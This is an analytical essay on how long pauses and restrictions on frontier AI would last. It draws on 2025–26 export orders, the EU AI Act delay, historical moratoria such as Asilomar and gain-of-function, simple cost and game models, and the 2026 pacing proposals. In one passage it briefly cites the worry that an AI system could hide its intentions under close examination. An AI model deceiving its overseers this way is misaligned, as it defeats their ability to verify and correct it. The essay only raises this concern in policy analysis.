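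The same change ended a stricter measure before it took effect. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule would have put the weights of advanced models under export control and capped sales of AI chips to many countries. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's officials announced that they were rescinding it. Mayer Brown describes what followed as a policy of not enforcing the rule, so it is hard to say whether this counts as a repeal.

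That rule would have been useful to the administration thirteen months later. According to Harvard Law Review, it would have created a category for model weights in the export regulations. Without that category, Lutnick had to rely on provisions written for other purposes. A government that removes a predecessor's restriction may also remove provisions it would need for a more careful one.

In January 2025 Trump told agencies to remove obstacles to American AI, but less than a year and a half later the same president was asking companies to show the government their models before release. The main change was that models could now find and exploit serious software flaws. New leaders may end a limit on frontier AI for political reasons, but they can also bring one back once they are frightened themselves. The new limit may be quite different from the old one. Biden's reporting duty was public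 and applied to every developer above a threshold, while Trump's 2026 restrictions combined a secret voluntary framework with a letter to one company.

### Postponement in Europe

A legislature can weaken a limit without repealing it by delaying its start date. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires the makers and users of "high-risk" systems to assess risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the systems. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

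The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties would have begun. The European Commission had argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. A delay also suited its aim of making European business more competitive.

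These duties concern how people use AI in sensitive decisions. The Act's separate rules for makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so the delay is only indirect evidence about frontier limits. It does show how vulnerable a rule is in the months before it takes effect, when companies can already calculate its cost but nobody has yet benefited from it. Firms that prepared early for August 2026 gained nothing, and some may now prepare more slowly for December 2027. If enough of them do, companies will again tell lawmakers that they are not ready.

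A pause that began only when models reached some dangerous capability would have the same weakness, as Anthropic's abandoned promise did.

| Limit | Time in force | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Export order on Mythos 5, for approved US institutions | 14 days | Exemption by letter |
| Export order on Fable 5 | 18 days | Withdrawal after a new classifier and promises |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days | Public launch after government tests |
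| US reporting duties of 2023 | Just under 15 months | Revocation by a new president |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Companies never had to comply | Rescission by a new administration |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | None by December 2026 | Postponement of 12 to 16 months |

Some rules that governments adopt are removed or delayed before they restrict anyone. Studies of how long restrictions last will probably omit these cases, which include the last two rows of the table, because the restrictions never began. Omitting them makes government limits look more durable than they are.

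European lawmakers also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, along with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, in the same package that postponed other duties. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. The Grok scandal in January had shown how such tools harm the people pictured, and few respectable companies would lose money by giving them up. The ban was narrow and addressed a harm that people had already suffered. Most limits on frontier AI would resemble the postponed duties, which were broad and costly and guarded against possible harms.

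## Moratoria on other technologies

Schools began banning ChatGPT only four years ago, so AI restrictions are too recent to show how they fare over decades. Moratoria on older technologies have longer histories, and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has divided them into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. Six well-known cases fit that division badly. One pause ended after three years and later returned as a ban, and another collapsed before a treaty restored part of it. Even the moratorium that seems closest to having ended quickly left rules that laboratories still follow half a century later.

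### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain would escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The group conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,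 1973-1980*, the pause was voluntary and everyone followed it.

The scientists were to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found an adequate way to stop the molecules from spreading. Berg and his colleagues also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which set a time for reconsidering the moratorium.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and on 27 February 1975, 216 days after the letter, most of them agreed that the work should resume. They still knew little about the hazards, which the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes as "extremely difficult" to evaluate. But they had realised that they could breed weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. They lifted the moratorium partly because they expected such strains to make experiments safer by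 many orders of magnitude, although most of the strains did not exist yet.

They also agreed on four levels of precaution, ranging from lab coats and a ban on eating at the lowest level to airlocks and compulsory showers at the highest. Some experiments remained off limits, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments it required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, later described what followed as half a decade of recriminations, with angry hearings, proposed laws and attempts to stop the research in court (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). None of the bills became law. Within a few years experience suggested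 that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH could relax its guidelines as scientists learned more. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but require less of low-risk work (NIH, 2026).

Commercial interests were already involved during the moratorium. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after the moratorium began, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The historian Doogab Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that commercial interests grew stronger before the conference and especially after it. But few of the scientists at Asilomar knew about the patent application, so it helps explain the race that followed more than the decision to resume research.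 In that race, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules while trying to copy the gene for insulin.

### The gain-of-function pause that came back

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work in 2012 and 2013. On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It promised to end the pause after adopting a new policy, which it expected to do in less than a year.

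The US pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. An advisory board commissioned a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits and finished its recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. On 19 December 2017, the health department issued a framework that required a special review before it funded the riskiest projects, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP that he would have liked to see whether the framework worked before the moratorium ended. But the government had promised only to write a policy before lifting the pause, and it had done so.

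The delay hurt few people. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, reported that the main funding agency had written to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts. The agency had made 1,008 grants the previous year. The pause also allowed exceptions. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the NIH's director, Francis Collins, said the NIH had kept funding some gain-of-function experiments throughout. Because so few laboratories were waiting, officials could miss their deadline by more than two years with little political consequence.

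In 2018 the moratorium on high-risk pathogen research would have seemed to be over for good. But many people came to suspect that a laboratory had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

In July 2026 the suspension led to a stricter policy. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that does any of seven things to any biological agent, such as making it spread more easily or rebuilding it after it has gone extinct, if the research could seriously harm society. The 2014 pause had covered only three kinds of virus. The suspension is to continue until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up a review body. The policy gives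 them until mid-January 2027 to issue the guidance, although CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the government planned for the policy to take effect in mid-November.

The policy leaves privately funded research legal, and it may be hard to apply. 虎嗅网 reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, warned that it could be too loose or too strict. Still, a pause that most people would once have counted as lifted has become a prohibition with no end date. Between the pause and the prohibition, the research went ahead under review for more than seven years, about twice as long as the pause itself.

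### Cloning and edited embryos

Scientists debated editing human embryos much as they had debated recombinant DNA. *Trust in Science* points out that in both cases informal talks among colleagues led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a large conference. The Asilomar conference refined and partly lifted the ban on recombinant DNA work, whereas the ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy has lasted.

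One reason is that the Asilomar organisers excluded the moral questions. Yi recounts that David Baltimore, who opened the conference, told participants to set aside the genetic engineering of humans, along with military uses. That left a technical problem, which they could address with weakened bacteria and airlocks. Nobody can contain an edited child in a laboratory, and better technique does not help persuade people who think parents should not choose their children's genes.

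In December 2015 an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from a gene-edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed it was appropriate. That month Congress also barred the US drug regulator from considering trials of the procedure. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui ignored the consensus and announced in November 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited. A court in China sent him to prison for three years. His case strengthened opposition to the procedure, even though it showed that a scientist could do the work in secret.

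Congress put its restriction in an annual spending bill, so it lapses unless lawmakers renew it. They have renewed it year after year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

Reproductive cloning has a similar history. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. His bioethics commission proposed a legal ban with a sunset clause of three to five years. Congress never passed a general ban, whereas Britain and dozens of other countries made reproductive cloning illegal. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. The restraint has lasted almost three decades in the United States without a general federal ban, probably because so few people want a cloned child.

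### Germany's three months

Germany's nuclear moratorium was a short pause that became permanent. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month suspension of Germany's recent decision to keep its 17 reactors running longer. The government also ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for a safety review.

In the review, the government's reactor experts judged German reactors better protected than Fukushima against flooding and power failure, the Japanese plant's main weaknesses. But Merkel had also appointed an ethics commission, which recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and the Green party had won a historic state election two weeks into the moratorium. By early June the cabinet had decided to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the seven oldest never restarted.

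The short moratorium contributed less to this outcome than is often assumed. An earlier government had passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel had loosened it only months before Fukushima. In 2011 she largely returned to a policy that already had a legal framework and the support of a party and a protest movement. A pause on a technology without such organised opponents might have ended on time.

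Germany's utilities lost valuable nuclear plants, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about 2.4 billion euros. Customers could still get electricity from coal, gas and renewables. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut the gas supply, Germany kept its last three reactors open for only three and a half extra months, until April 2023.

### The test moratorium that broke down

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on a nuclear test ban on 31 October 1958. The United States and Britain stopped testing that day, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more explosions in early November. President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year at a time as long as the talks made progress. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume, but none of the three countries resumed testing for another 20 months.

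On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a long series of nuclear tests, and the next month it set off the most powerful bomb in history. The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks of the first Soviet test. The moratorium had lasted 34 months and ended because the Soviet Union abandoned it, before the parties had negotiated the test ban it was meant to lead to.

The treaty of August 1963 was therefore a new agreement, reached after another round of testing and the Cuban missile crisis. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left the three countries free to test underground because they could not agree on inspections there. France and China did not join, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. Governments had abandoned the earlier pause before they banned the tests that alarmed the public most and were easiest to detect, so it would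 be a stretch to call the treaty a temporary pause made permanent.

### Why some lasted

| Moratorium | Start and end | Terms for lifting | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | Hazards better understood, or a way to contain them | Molecular biologists |
| Gain-of-function funding | October 2014 to December 2017; new suspension from May 2025, unended | In 2014, a new policy; in 2025, guidance and a review body for permitted work | A small group of laboratories |
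| Reproductive cloning | From 1997, unended | A review after three to five years in the US proposal | A few would-be parents |
| Heritable genome editing | From 2015, unended | Safety and broad social agreement | Some families with inherited diseases; researchers |
| German reactors | March 2011, then a phase-out completed in April 2023 | A three-month safety review | Utilities, taxpayers and electricity customers |
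| Nuclear tests | November 1958 to September 1961; partial ban from 1963 | A negotiated treaty | Weapons laboratories |

Commercial demand explains much of the difference in how long these moratoria lasted. Recombinant DNA promised cheap insulin and a new industry, and its moratorium ended after seven months. Few people stood to profit from cloning humans or making flu more infectious. But Germany closed its nuclear reactors even though they were profitable, so a profitable technology can still be shut down if enough voters oppose it and its owners can be compensated. Demand may also change. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, said it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, which will test how far the ban on embryo editing has lasted because there were few customers.

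Moral objections seem to make a restriction last longer than fear of an accident does, because engineers can reduce the chance of an accident. The worries about frontier AI are mostly about accidents. If developers offered a safeguard comparable to the weakened bacteria proposed at Asilomar in 1975, governments would probably let work resume before anyone had proved that it was effective. The scientists at Asilomar did the same, and it went well partly because the danger turned out to be small.

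Easy detection of violations helps ensure compliance with a ban but matters less to how long the ban remains in force. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses Asilomar alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later and is still in force. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after joining. Judged by its duration alone, the treaty would have counted as a success throughout that time.

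Substitutes may matter more. Germans had other sources of electricity, weapons designers could test underground, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead of edited. No other method could do what recombinant DNA did. In a frontier AI pause the substitute would be an older model, which, like Samsung's in-house one, would satisfy people less each year. (It is easy to find a substitute in each lasting case once one knows that it lasted, so this pattern deserves some suspicion.)

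The 2014 gain-of-function pause suggests that the default, meaning what happens if nobody acts, also matters. Officials had to produce a new policy before they could lift the pause, and it continued while they were slow to do so. The restriction on embryo editing has the opposite default, since Congress must renew it every year, yet it has lasted much longer. Germany's moratorium was due to expire automatically but became permanent. The default probably decides the outcome when few people care, but many people would care about a frontier AI pause.

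### Bans that nobody remembers

Six famous cases cannot show how often moratoria end, and the broader lists also have problems. The writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of a technology in the past 1,000 years and found about 40. He concludes in *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, that bans only postpone a technology and have become shorter as technological change has sped up.

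Kelly's chart shows prohibitions getting shorter over time, but it includes only those that had ended. Recent prohibitions could be counted only if they were short, which could produce the trend by itself. Kelly may still be right about the trend, but his chart can't establish it.

Matthijs Maas reaches a more hopeful conclusion in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He lists technologies that governments delayed or gave up, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He argues that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons that were never built. His list has the opposite weakness to Kelly's, because he was looking for restraint, and some of the projects may have been dropped only because they were expensive or worked badly. The two writers also disagree on how long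 Japan's shoguns banned guns, with Kelly saying a century and Maas 250 years.

Maas does not think the history favours restraint on AI. Past projects were easier to stop when success was distant and uncertain and they had nothing to sell in the meantime, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He judged in 2022 that these features were weak or absent for AI. Public dislike has grown since then, to judge by the parents' campaigns and the 2026 elections, but AI companies now have far more to sell.

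The most systematic collection, *Moratorium Nation*, lists 222 local moratoria on land use in 30 American states. Its database includes moratoria that have not ended, and marks each entry as active, extended, replaced, expired, rescinded or pending. Most run for 6 to 12 months while officials study a problem and write permanent rules. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, permanent rules have replaced many of them on that schedule.

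Permanent rules often replace these moratoria, as the NIH's guidelines replaced the moratorium of 1974, so quick repeal and permanent prohibition are not the only possible outcomes. A township that pauses building permits is a poor model for a government that pauses frontier AI, because the township faces no foreign rival and usually knows how to write the rules it is waiting for.

None of the technologies in these lists combined AI's pace of development with its expected profits. The gain-of-function pause held up a few virologists for 38 months while they waited for a policy. If governments had imposed an equally long pause on AI when ChatGPT appeared, it would have lasted until the end of January 2026, and every model that led them to change their minds about AI during that time would have arrived late or not at all.

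## Arguments and forecasts about how long a frontier AI pause would last

A government can lift a restriction on AI without changing its mind about how dangerous AI is. A simple model shows how. Suppose that an authority reviews its restriction once a year and keeps it only while

s·p·L > B + E

Here p is the chance of serious harm in the coming year if nobody is restricted, and L is the size of the loss. The authority may control only some of the developers who could cause the harm, so s is the share of the risk that its restriction removes. B is the benefit people give up because of the restriction, and E is the cost of enforcing it.

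In a purely illustrative case, p = 1%, L = 1,000, B = 6 and E = 1. If the restriction binds every serious developer, s = 1 and the restriction prevents an expected loss of 10 at a cost of 7, so the authority keeps it. If rivals elsewhere carry on and s falls to 0.3, the restriction prevents an expected loss of only 3 at the same cost, so the authority lifts it, even though it still believes that the chance of harm is 1% and that the loss would be 1,000.

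Most of the explanations for reversed bans fit this formula. Visible benefits raise B. Poor enforcement raises E and lowers s, and unrestricted rivals also lower s. A company that meets a regulator's conditions lowers p. New leaders may estimate p and L differently.

The model can also estimate how long a restriction would last. Suppose the restriction binds every developer, but B grows by 10% a year because people increasingly want the missing AI models. The loss from the restriction is 9.8 after four years, when the authority still keeps it, and 10.7 after five, when the authority lifts it. If B grows by 30% a year, the restriction ends after two years. Estimates of the danger could also grow, which would make the restriction last longer.

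A company would usually end a pause on frontier AI sooner than a government would, even if the two agreed about the danger. This is because the company counts all the revenue it gives up, but most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

### The value of waiting, and of an end date

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits undervalues waiting when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming. They were writing about development that destroys a natural environment, but the reasoning also applies to publishing a model's weights.

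Suppose the model would bring benefits of 6 this year and 6 next year, but has a 1% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 1,000. Publishing now has a positive expected value of 12 − 10 = 2. If a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, the developer could instead give up this year's benefit and publish next year only if the model is safe. Waiting has an expected value of 99% of 6, or 5.94, which is almost three times as much.

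If the developer learns nothing during the year, however, waiting is a mistake. Next year it will face the same expected loss of 10 with only 6 left to gain, so it won't publish, and it will have given up the expected net gain of 2 from publishing now. The value of a pause therefore depends heavily on what people learn during it, and also on how hard the alternative is to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts on its own computers, so it has less reason to wait before releasing one.

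Waiting can also do irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will count such deaths as part of B.

An end date matters because changing a law takes effort. Suppose that winning a vote in the legislature costs 2, and that a pause costs 7 a year, as before. If the pause has a sunset clause, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, and they will bother only if it prevents an expected loss of more than 9. If the law is open-ended, its opponents have to win the vote, and they will bother only once it prevents less than 5. Between 5 and 9, the wording of the law alone decides whether the pause continues. (Where supporters are determined, the wording matters less. Congress has renewed its restriction on editing embryos every year since 2015.)

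### The case that a pause would not hold

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause could work and whether it would help. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises the debate and reports that most participants expected any pause to be temporary.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the most detailed case that a pause would fail. She thought an international agreement was unlikely because countries had so much to gain by staying out or cheating. She expected that if only some Western countries paused, illegal laboratories would appear inside them and rent computers abroad. She also expected the researchers who cared least about safety to take jobs in countries without a pause, whose governments would invest heavily to get ahead. Legal laboratories,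 she predicted, would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by building smaller but more efficient models.

The pause would also get harder to enforce each year as chips became cheaper. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money buys 16 times as much after ten years. As other countries caught up, politicians in the pausing countries would also come under growing pressure to lift the pause quickly.

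In the model's terms, s falls and E rises throughout the pause. Belrose also doubted that people would learn much during that time. Safety researchers would have to work with models no better than GPT-4, and she thought their theorising before such models existed had mostly been unproductive.

Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people much. He compares studying their safety then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks the models of 2026 are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause now would be more useful than the one people debated in 2023, because researchers could learn more during it.

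Belrose's warning about rivals has weakened less. Alexander describes a "surgical" pause, in which the leading developer stops just before its models become dangerous and does safety research until its nearest rival has almost caught up. If that rival is two years behind, the pause can last almost two years. Such a pause needs no treaty, but someone has to judge correctly when the danger is near and how far behind the rival is. The leading American companies are now so close that one of them could pause this way for only a few months.

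Some people argue that a careful company would make matters worse by pausing. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, writes that safety measures are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up, and the industry would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) On this view, s is negative for a company that pauses alone, so no estimate of the danger, however high, could justify doing so.

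Alexander took a related position in the autumn of 2026, when he criticised a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is still a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If both fail, he wants to keep open what he calls plan C, in which the careful companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they could, work on making it safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up.

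Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to a nationalist race for AI, despite its gentler tone. In both cases, people who see themselves as the good guys speed up because they distrust everyone else. His objection also bears on how long any pause could last, because if each developer believes it is the careful one, each has a reason to resume before the others do.

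Häggström rejects the calculation. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. The formula gives the same answer if L is large enough and s is above zero. With s at 0.3, raising L from 1,000 to 10,000 brings the expected benefit of restraint to 30, well above the cost of 7. So Häggström and Decker disagree more about whether a lone company's pause reduces or increases the danger than about how much danger justifies a pause.

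Nobody has good evidence on how long a frontier AI pause would last. It depends partly on whether other companies would join, which one company might find out by pausing first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if the others do not join. The company would lose some of its lead, but the loss would be limited.

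Irving also points out that a company making a conditional promise to pause would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really paused, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. A nervous company could treat any rumour of a rival's training run as a reason to resume. Such a pause might easily end after a few weeks, or last for years if the others joined, and its rules don't show which is more likely.

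### The case that a pause would not end

Matthew Barnett worried instead about a very long delay, and in the 2023 debate he put the chance of one at between 10% and 50%. He meant legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market, with no fixed or predictable end date. He counted AI as advanced if it could cheaply do almost any intellectual work.

Barnett's estimate is the chance that governments would both impose the restrictions and keep them. The chance that a pause would last, once imposed, must be at least as high. If there were a 50% chance of governments imposing a serious pause, for example, his range would imply a 20% to 100% chance that it would turn into the long delay he feared. That range is very wide, and Barnett presented his estimate as a judgement, not a calculation.

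His reasons are more useful than the numbers. Governments might ban development indefinitely from the start, or extend a temporary ban, as Germany did with its nuclear moratorium. They might also regulate so strictly that development stopped in practice, much as nuclear plant construction in the United States remained legal but became very rare.

He argued that a temporary pause would tend to continue because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe. The main worry is a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. If the law required proof that a system was not doing this, he doubted that developers could supply it in six months, or perhaps even in decades.

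A pause would also become more frightening to lift the longer it lasted. Chips would keep improving while nobody used them to train better models, so developers could make a sudden leap once the pause ended. People in the field call this unused capacity a compute overhang. A government that foresaw the leap might extend the pause, which would increase the overhang.

At the rate of improvement that Belrose used, a six-month pause would give developers only about 15% more computing power for their money, and a two-year pause about 1.7 times as much. After ten years it would be 16 times as much. The overhang is therefore a weak objection to a short pause and a strong reason to fear the end of a long one. (Developers might also stockpile chips during a pause, which would make the leap larger.)

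Barnett thought a very long pause would be hard to sustain. He argued that as the cost of training fell, governments would need global surveillance, and probably a world government, to stop anyone from building advanced AI. He opposed a long pause partly because he feared these measures.

Alexander thought these fears of a world dictatorship were silly, because the usual problem with ambitious treaties is that governments never sign them or that they don't work. Voters may dislike AI, he wrote, but they would stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. He also tried to estimate the longest delay a pause could cause, using an online tool that forecast the arrival of transformative AI in 2040. No matter how drastically he cut the supply of computing power, the forecast never moved past 2070. The tool's starting date now looks late, but the exercise suggests that a very strict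 pause might delay AI by decades rather than permanently.

Alexander didn't entirely dismiss Barnett's argument. He pointed out that California had more or less stopped building houses, which people a century earlier would have thought impossible without a police state. Officials didn't need one because they could refuse permits one project at a time.

The Asilomar scientists and Italy's data-protection authority both ended their restrictions without solving the hardest problem, so a government might not insist on proof before ending a pause. But those restrictions applied to things people already wanted or used. A pause on training might be closer to what Barnett describes, because voters would not know what benefits they were missing and the feared harm would be much greater.

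### Pauses with conditions and inspectors

David Manheim thought the length of a pause would depend on how governments designed it. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), he rejected an immediate temporary pause because nobody could monitor or enforce one. He also thought that if one company or country announced it was stopping, others would have no reason to believe it without some assurance, and that the least responsible developers would benefit.

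He proposed an international agreement that would sort future models into three groups by risk. Developers could freely release low-risk models, would need approval for high-risk ones, and could not build those that posed an unacceptable risk. Existing models would remain available. A permanent body would set the boundaries between the groups, because advances in technology would soon make any fixed rule outdated.

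The ban on each dangerous type of model would have no end date, but the body would relax it once safety experts agreed that models of that type were safe enough. The pause might therefore last a year for one type of model and be permanent for another.

Manheim wanted countries to immediately pass laws that, starting in 2025, would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 until an international body had reviewed it. No such body existed by the end of 2025. If countries had passed those laws, the ban would have started anyway and continued until they set one up. A pause can therefore become open-ended by accident even if it has a sensible condition for ending.

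After the debate, Manheim conceded part of Barnett's case. Alexander quotes him as mostly convinced that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. He still did not believe governments would keep a policy indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. The two differ mainly over whether everyone would ever agree on that. If some experts always thought the danger remained, Manheim's proposed regulatory body would never have the consensus it needed to relax the rules.

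An agreement also needs inspectors, and game theory can show how quickly they must detect cheating. Suppose two companies agree to pause, and each earns 3 a year while both comply. If one secretly trains a new model, it earns 5 a year until it is caught. After that both race, and each earns only 1 a year. Each company values a given amount earned next year at 80% of the same amount earned this year, and discounts every later year at the same rate.

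Suppose two companies agree to pause, and each values next year's gains at 80% of this year's. If d is that 80% and k is the number of years cheating can go undetected, a company gains by cheating when dᵏ is less than one half. At three years, 0.8³ = 0.51, so neither company cheats. At four years, 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so both are tempted and the pause collapses. If the companies expected the race to end soon, they would care less about later years. If d were 60%, inspectors would have to catch cheating within a year.

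These numbers are also invented, but they show why people who want a pause focus on chips and inspections. The usual proposal is to track the advanced chips that large training runs require. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do. He calls this the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

Governments could also give inspectors more time by stopping development well short of the danger. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this by limiting the country's uranium and centrifuges so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. That gave other governments time to react if Iran broke the rules. An AI agreement could set its limit two or three years of work below the dangerous level. This margin would be harder to measure than Iran's, since a better model speeds up work on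 the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not help to enrich more uranium.

But good inspection alone cannot keep an agreement in force. Under a new president, the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, less than three years after joining it, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept to its limits.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, many people inside the AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

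The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to do it together. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted to prepare for later coordination. Their request therefore doesn't specify how long a pause would last, but such tools could help a future pause last longer, because better inspection would reduce how long cheating could go undetected.

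Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden" against new abilities. A pause for that purpose could end once banks, hospitals and governments had repaired their software, even if nobody had learned how to control a more capable model.

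On 4 September the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI set a much harder condition. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, and to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems. Progress on safety has no agreed unit of measurement, so the companies and their critics could argue for years about whether the companies had met that condition.

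Amodei's first essay on the subject followed in mid-September. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevented this. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why anyone should trust the industry to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. This affects how long a slowdown would last as well as whether it would be fair. A company that sets its own pace can decide when to speed up again. A company in the lead may welcome rules that freeze everyone's position, so it could want to prolong a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with safety.

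In November, Amodei proposed a more specific limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially, according to the passage Häggström quotes. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

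This is a deployment limit rather than a pause, because the company could keep training models during the wait, with help from older AI. Each wait would end automatically, but the rule would apply to every new model and have no end date. This might make the rule durable, since companies would never face a long halt that they badly wanted to escape. An agency could also tighten the rule without a new law from Congress.

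In September, Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, and the wait looks rather short by comparison. Even if each 90-day wait delayed progress by a full 90 days, gaining one year would take four generations of models. It would take six generations with 60-day waits and 26 with Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. The real delay would be smaller because researchers would keep working during each wait. An agency would have to make the wait much longer to gain the whole year before models reached a critical level.

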